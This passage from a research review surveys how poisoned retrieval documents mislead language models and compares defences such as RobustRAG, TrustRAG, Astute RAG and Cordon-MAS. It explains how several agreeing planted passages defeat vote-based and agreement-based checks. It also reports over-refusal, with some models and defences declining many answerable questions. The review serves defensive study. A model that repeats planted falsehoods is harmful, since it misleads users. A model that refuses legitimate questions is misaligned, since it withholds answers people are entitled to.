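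This supports the idea that something about the topic of COVID-19 made the models more resistant, but it doesn't show that exposure was the reason. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, so if most of the COVID-19 treatments were ineffective, a model could have done well just by doubting any claimed cure. Safety training could have taught models to do that. The samples are also small, so each COVID-19 question is worth about 4.5 percentage points in the tests without documents.

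A better test of the exposure explanation would use models with public training data. Researchers could count how often each false claim and its correction appear in the data, then check whether models resist the frequently debunked claims better within each set of questions. The general set would suit this test because people have discussed some of its claims more widely than others. Some concern niche remedies, such as using duct tape to treat warts.

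Accurate documents also protected the models, as they did in the general tests of poisoned passages. On general health questions whose wording agreed with the truth, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 1.7% of the time when given only one of the machine-written falsehoods. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39% or 45%, depending on which document came first. The model often answered all the questions correctly when eight of ten passages were helpful and the other two were false.

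### Medical evidence about poisons and bowling balls

The falsehoods in these studies could plausibly be true, so it is often unclear whether a model knew better. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* tested much more obvious ones. The researchers took 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each with reports of the clinical trials that answer it. They then replaced the real treatment, throughout both the question and the reports, with one of four things:

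| Replacement | Example |
|---|---|
| An invented word | "Blirbex" |
| A real treatment, usually for another condition | Penicillin |
| An everyday object | A bowling ball |
| A toxic or illegal substance | Heroin |

Everything else in the reports stayed the same, so a trial's finding that a drug improved survival might become a finding that mustard gas did.

Nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and several open models, answered the questions. They could answer "uncertain", and one version of the test allowed free-form answers. Checks of the replies found no refusals on safety grounds. Without the reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered questions than for the real ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, regardless of what had replaced the original treatment.

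Telling the models to be sceptical helped only slightly. Even then, replacing the real treatment raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points.

The invented words allow a rough comparison between what models know and what they don't. No model can know whether blirbex is a good treatment, but every model in the study has surely learned that heroin is dangerous and that a bowling ball is not a medicine. The models' final answers were still broadly similar across all four kinds of replacement. If their answers had depended on this knowledge, they should have rejected the reports about heroin and bowling balls far more often.

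The written reasoning shows that some models noticed the problem. In one reply, the model objected that cocaine would not be part of a treatment for HIV and questioned the article's reliability. In another, the model explained away a SIM card as perhaps a flat, absorbable material. Signs of doubt were rare for toxic substances once the reports were present, and up to 80% of the replies showed none.

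The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish Qwen2.5-7B's internal representations of treatments from those of everyday objects. They applied it as the model processed a text in which doctors used a "toaster" as a treatment. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled the toaster a treatment. This didn't happen when they inserted the word into random sentences from medical trials. The researchers interpret the change as a rapid loss of the model's original knowledge of toasters. A simpler interpretation is that the change reflected the word's role in the text. A person reading the same text would also understand that "toaster" was supposed to be the treatment, without forgetting what a toaster is.

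The questions encouraged the models to go along with the reports by asking what the given studies showed. A model can answer that correctly without endorsing the treatment. A doctor reading the same papers might say that the trials reported a benefit, but would surely add that something was badly wrong with them. Most replies did not include this warning.

One model in the study, GPT-5-mini, both wrote the altered reports and read them. It refused to write reports for three of the 203 toxic substances, including one in a trial that treated infants, but it never refused when reading the finished reports. The difference is very small, but it fits the earlier evidence that a model's behaviour as a writer is a poor guide to its behaviour as a reader.

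### Knowledge as a possible cause

Some of these results suggest that knowledge reduces errors. Models corrected basic health falsehoods more often than advanced ones, and they fabricated fewer citations when asked about well-known medical sources. But Phi-4's advantage on COVID-19 was no larger with harmful documents than without them. None of these comparisons rules out the confounding described earlier.

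The evidence that knowledge is not enough is stronger. The models in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* almost certainly knew that heroin is harmful, and the models in *When helpfulness backfires* knew that two drug names meant the same thing. Law has no equally clear test. Researchers could create one by altering court decisions in the same way, for instance by naming the losing party in a famous case as the winner. They would first have to confirm that each model knew the real outcome.

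None of this evidence shows whether knowledge makes models refuse more often, because these studies mostly measured corrections, wrong answers or fabricated citations.

A small addition to *AdversaRiskQA* could show more directly whether models correct false premises more often when they know the relevant facts. Researchers would ask each model whether each premise was true before using it in a prompt, then compare the correction rates for known and unknown facts within each field. The main difficulty is that the strongest models rarely fail. GPT-5 failed to correct only 7 of the 100 false legal premises and 23 of the 200 about health, so a useful comparison would need a larger or harder set of questions, particularly in law.

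## Training and system designs that make models decline or correct at the right time

Models sometimes repeat falsehoods even when they know the truth, so researchers have built systems that check documents before relying on them. The defences that Zou and colleagues tried against PoisonedRAG examined only the wording or number of passages. Later systems check whether the documents agree, compare them with the model's own knowledge, search the model's training data, or keep the documents away from the model that writes the answer. Developers can also train the model to decline. Each of these remedies can block correct answers as well as false ones.

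### Agreement among documents

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers from each passage separately, so a false passage can spoil only one answer. In multiple-choice tests, the system takes a vote among the answers. In open questions, the same answer can appear in different words, so one version counts keywords across the answers and asks the model to reply using only the most common ones. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next word.

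Imagine a system that retrieves five passages about who runs OpenAI and answers with the name that most of them give. If an attacker has planted one false passage naming Tim Cook, Sam Altman still wins by four votes to one. With three false passages, Cook wins by three votes to two, and the system gives the attacker's answer.

In practice, votes are often closer because many genuine passages don't contain the answer. If only one of the four genuine passages names Altman and the model answers "I don't know" for the other three, a single false passage produces a tie.

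Xiang and colleagues can prove that planted passages cannot change some answers. Suppose the system retrieves k passages and an attacker can plant up to k′ of them. The planted passages push out only the lowest-ranked genuine ones, so at least k − k′ genuine passages remain. If the leading answer among these is ahead by more than k′ votes, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. For example, if one of five passages is planted and the other four yield four votes for Altman, the lead of four is enough. If three are planted, the two genuine votes give a lead of two, which three planted votes can overturn.

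The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. It applies only if the attacker controls a limited number of the retrieved passages, and it is useful only if the passages with the right answer outnumber the false ones. It does not cover an attacker who fills the whole context, as in the original PoisonedRAG experiment.

When one of the ten passages was planted, the keyword version running on Mistral-7B was guaranteed to answer 38% of questions about recent news correctly. The guarantee covered no questions when half the passages were false. Without an attack, this version's accuracy was 71%, slightly above the 69% of an undefended system.

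Later tests found a much larger loss of correct answers. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, ran RobustRAG with GPT-4o on clean documents. Accuracy fell from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions, from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA and from 81% to 56% on MS-MARCO. Many HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two passages, which a model can't do if it sees one passage at a time. On Natural Questions, the model may instead have declined too readily when it had only one passage to go on. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, saw frequent refusals when they ran RobustRAG with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose accuracy fell from 53.7% to 45.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy didn't fall in the same test.

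### The model's own knowledge

When false passages outnumber true ones, a system needs evidence from outside the documents. Astute RAG gets this evidence by asking the model to write a passage from memory before it compares sources. The model may write nothing if it has no reliable information. The model then sorts all the passages, each labeled with its source, into groups whose members agree, and discards any irrelevant ones. It proposes an answer for each group and chooses the one that seems most reliable.

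TrustRAG filters the retrieved passages before making a similar comparison. It divides them into two clusters according to their vectors and removes a cluster whose members are suspiciously alike, because an attacker who generates several passages for one question tends to produce near-copies. RobustRAG, by contrast, treats agreement as a sign of truth.

Zhou, Lee and colleagues compared the defences using Llama-3.1-8B and PoisonedRAG passages. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions:

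| Poisoned share of passages | No defence | RobustRAG | Astute RAG | TrustRAG, filter only | TrustRAG, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 11% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 18% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 24% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 29% | 6% | 2% |

RobustRAG failed more often as false passages made up more of the vote. TrustRAG's filter worked well against several similar false passages but poorly against a single one, which has no near-copies. In that case, most of the protection came from comparing the passage with the model's own knowledge, which lowered the attack success rate from 50% to 9%.

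When every passage was false, TrustRAG answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 70% for Llama-3.1-8B without documents. The model may recall more when it writes out what it remembers before answering, as thinking helped models do in Calderon and colleagues' experiments.

This approach should help least on subjects the model knows least about. If the model has never learned who runs a small company, it will write either no passage about the company or an invented one. Neither can help it detect a false document, and an invented passage might happen to agree with that document.

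The evidence for this is mixed. Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG on ordinary Google results for four sets of questions. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly without documents, and how many percentage points Astute RAG gained over ordinary RAG:

| Question set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Gain | Mistral-Nemo alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 82.0% | +7.4 | 67.8% | +7.1 |
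| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 50.4% | +2.1 | 34.3% | +0.3 |
| Natural Questions | 47.1% | +7.8 | 29.8% | +3.4 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 29.8% | +8.4 | 23.0% | 0.0 |

As expected, Mistral-Nemo gained most where its own knowledge was strongest and nothing where it was weakest. But Claude gained most on PopQA, where its knowledge was weakest. One likely reason is that these search results were mostly unhelpful rather than deliberately false. About 70% of the passages did not directly contain the answer, and a model can discard an irrelevant passage without being able to answer the question. The prediction that gains follow prior knowledge matters more for convincing falsehoods, which this experiment did not add to the search results.

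Neither Astute RAG nor TrustRAG reduced overall accuracy in its developers' main tests. TrustRAG matched or beat an undefended system on clean documents with all three models and all three question sets. It took about twice as long as ordinary RAG. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Astute RAG, Claude was right either with documents or without them, but not both, on 19.2% of questions. Astute RAG chose the right answer in about 80% of these cases, so it still got roughly 4% of all questions wrong even though one of the two methods had answered correctly.

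### Evidence from the training data

A model's own account of what it knows can be wrong, so Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, checked its training data. They used Pythia-12B, an open model whose training data is public. Their system, RETAIN, searches that data for the ten passages closest to a question. A copy of Pythia trained for this task judges whether each passage contains enough information to answer. If none does, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise, another trained copy answers with the help of the first passage that does.

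Kusuma and colleagues define knowledge by what is in the training data rather than by baseline correctness. They count a question as answerable if the answer appears in a training document, even if the model can't recall it. An earlier method classed questions as unknown unless the model answered them correctly every time. Kusuma and colleagues found the answers to 94.7% of those "unknown" questions in the training data. The share of answerable questions in their whole test set was the same, so being classed as unknown doesn't seem to have indicated that the information was missing.

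In this study, precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it answers correctly:

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, told to decline if it doesn't know | 30.3% | 31.3% |
| With training passages added | 38.9% | 41.1% |
| With passages and the answerability check | 49.9% | 43.6% |
| Complete RETAIN, with a trained answering model | 62.8% | 54.9% |

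Much of the improvement came from restating the facts in the model's input and training it to use them. The clearest effect of the answerability check is the rise in precision from 38.9% to 49.9%, because the two systems compared differed only in that step.

RETAIN declined about 1,950 of the 11,266 test questions, judging by the published figures. Only 594 of the test questions had no answer in the training data, so RETAIN must have declined at least 1,350, or about 13%, of the answerable questions. It still answered about 5,850 questions correctly, compared with about 3,340 for Pythia alone.

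Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't build such a system for most leading models. Building the main search index took 240 hours on three high-end processors, even for Pythia's comparatively small training set. The documents it finds may also be false, since a training set can contain the same myths and planted falsehoods as a RAG collection.

### Keeping documents away from the final model

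A model may notice a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to look for contradictions among its passages and ignore suspicious information. This lowered the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%. They propose keeping the documents from the model that writes the answer.

Cordon-MAS divides the work among four agents, all running on the same language model in the main tests. The Extractor reads the documents and reduces them to short claims, such as "Tim Cook – runs – OpenAI", without the surrounding rhetoric. The Auditor sees only these claims and gives each a risk score:

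risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence measures how much the answer would change without the claim. Support is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with it. The Auditor rejects claims with a risk above 0.65. The Gate then checks whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, and the Synthesizer writes an answer using only those claims.

Suppose the claim about Cook has an influence of 0.9. If no other document supports it, its risk is 0.9 and the Auditor rejects it. If other planted documents raise its support to 0.6, its risk falls to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the claim passes.

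When one of the ten documents was planted, the attack succeeded on 2.1% of questions, compared with 27.5% for an undefended system and 14.3% for RobustRAG. These are averages over five question sets of about 50 questions each.

The Auditor may protect the system more than the separation of roles does. In another set of runs, removing the Auditor raised the attack success rate from 6% to 41%, even though the Synthesizer still saw no documents. Reducing a false passage to a short claim makes it less persuasive, but the claim is still false. The system therefore still relies mainly on agreement among sources, which, like voting, can fail when several planted documents support each other. In that case, 70% of their claims passed the Auditor.

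Yu, Xing and colleagues also tested an attack using five planted documents that presented a falsehood as a correction of earlier beliefs. For this test, they let the Auditor use the model's own knowledge to judge whether claims were plausible. With the defence, the attack succeeded on 26% of questions in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, compared with 62% without it, and on none in Natural Questions. The difference is consistent with the idea that a model's own knowledge helps more with familiar facts, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

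The 2.1% average may be too optimistic. On a larger sample of 100 SciFact questions, the attack succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 2% in the main test. The paper also reports 26.5% for an attack with several agreeing documents, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the larger sample and how much from a stronger attack.

Cordon-MAS pays for its protection by declining often. On clean documents it answered only 60% of questions, and only 40% on HotpotQA, because the Extractor treats each document separately and misses answers that depend on two of them. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the share of those answers that were correct gives its overall accuracy:

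| Question set | Questions answered | Correct, Cordon-MAS | Correct, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 74% | 64% | 46% |
| MS-MARCO | 79% | 64% | 67% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 39% | 66% |

On SciFact, the defence produced more correct answers and fewer false ones. On Natural Questions, it lowered accuracy by 27 points in a test where the attack succeeded against an undefended system only 8% of the time. An operator would accept that loss only if they expected many attacks or considered a wrong answer much worse than none.

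The same study found that TrustRAG barely helped. Attacks still succeeded 26.0% of the time, and TrustRAG blocked 27% of clean questions but only 12% of poisoned ones. These results conflict sharply with those of Zhou, Lee and colleagues. The attacks differed, and Yu and colleagues describe TrustRAG as scoring agreement among sources but don't mention its comparison with the model's own knowledge, so they may have tested a weaker version.

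### Training a model to decline

Developers can also teach a model to say "I don't know" by training it on questions it gets wrong, paired with refusals. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this works much better for some errors than for others.

They distinguished errors by whether the model was drawing on something it had learned about the subject. If Llama-3-8B has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston, it may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with Portland simply because Portland is a city. But if it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is probably relying on a real association, since Obama lived and worked there, and applying it to the wrong question. (He was born in Honolulu.)

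To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence. They classed an error as associated if this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer. About 16% of Llama's errors were of this kind.

They then trained the model on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left as they were. On new questions, it declined at these rates:

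| What the model had answered before training | Declined after training |
|---|---|
| Unassociated error | 82% |
| Associated error | 28% |
| Correct answer | 29.5% |

The model declined questions that had led to associated errors no more often than questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead hardly helped, because the model then declined only 33% of the questions behind new associated errors and 23.5% of those behind unassociated ones.

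The explanation seems to be how the model produces each kind of answer. For an unassociated error, little information about the subject reaches the point where the model chooses its next word. The model's internal states for these errors are therefore similar, and it can learn to respond to all of them with a refusal. The model produces associated errors by much the same process as correct recall, so their internal states are mixed in with those of correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier trained on these states scored 0.93 at separating unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.69 for associated errors.

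Some of this similarity comes from the sorting method, which defined associated errors by their reliance on the subject's name. But the researchers found the same pattern in measurements they had not used for sorting, such as the strength of the model's internal representation of the subject.

Training a model to decline loses more correct answers when the subjects are well known. For roughly the most popular third of subjects, Llama originally answered about 52% of questions correctly, made associated errors on 14% and unassociated errors on 34%. If the refusal rates in the table apply to these subjects, then for every 100 questions, training would remove about 32 of the 48 wrong answers and 15 of the 52 correct ones. Most of the remaining errors would be associated ones, which sound as confident as correct answers. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors,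 so training would remove very few correct answers.

The experiment used short factual sentences without retrieved documents. A poisoned passage could make the problem worse by supplying a strong association with the wrong answer, but the study didn't test this.

### Declining when the documents are flawed

Training a model to recognise gaps in its knowledge doesn't necessarily teach it to recognise faults in documents. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the latter in *RefusalBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the biology test of the same name. They took questions that leading models could answer from documents and introduced one of six problems:

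| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The company" could mean either of two companies |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The text no longer names the chief executive |
| False premise | The question is about a division that doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two salaries |
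| Request for an opinion | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes |

Some changes were mild enough that the model should still have answered. For the others, it had to decline and give the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 did this best with a single document, succeeding 73.0% of the time. Its rate was only 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

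These scores understate how often models declined, because a refusal with the wrong reason counted as a failure. The share of flawed questions that models answered is a better guide to fabrication. With one document, models answered an average of 12% of both the questions with missing information and those with contradictions. The averages rose to 57% and 44% with several documents, which is what RAG systems normally supply. The increase is large, though the two versions used different questions.

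Models that declined more flawed questions also tended to decline more good ones. GPT-4o declined all but 4.3% of the flawed single-document questions, but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. It was therefore cautious in general, much as Qwen2.5-7B became when Zhou, Huang and colleagues gave it irrelevant documents.

Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of thinking improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Muhamed and colleagues are more hopeful about training, partly because OLMo-2 models trained on preferences between better and worse replies did better than versions trained only to imitate good ones. But refusal accuracy rose by only 2.8 points on average, and even the best OLMo-2 model reached only 19.3%. The models received general training rather than practice at spotting flawed documents, so these results are weak evidence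 of how much targeted training could achieve.
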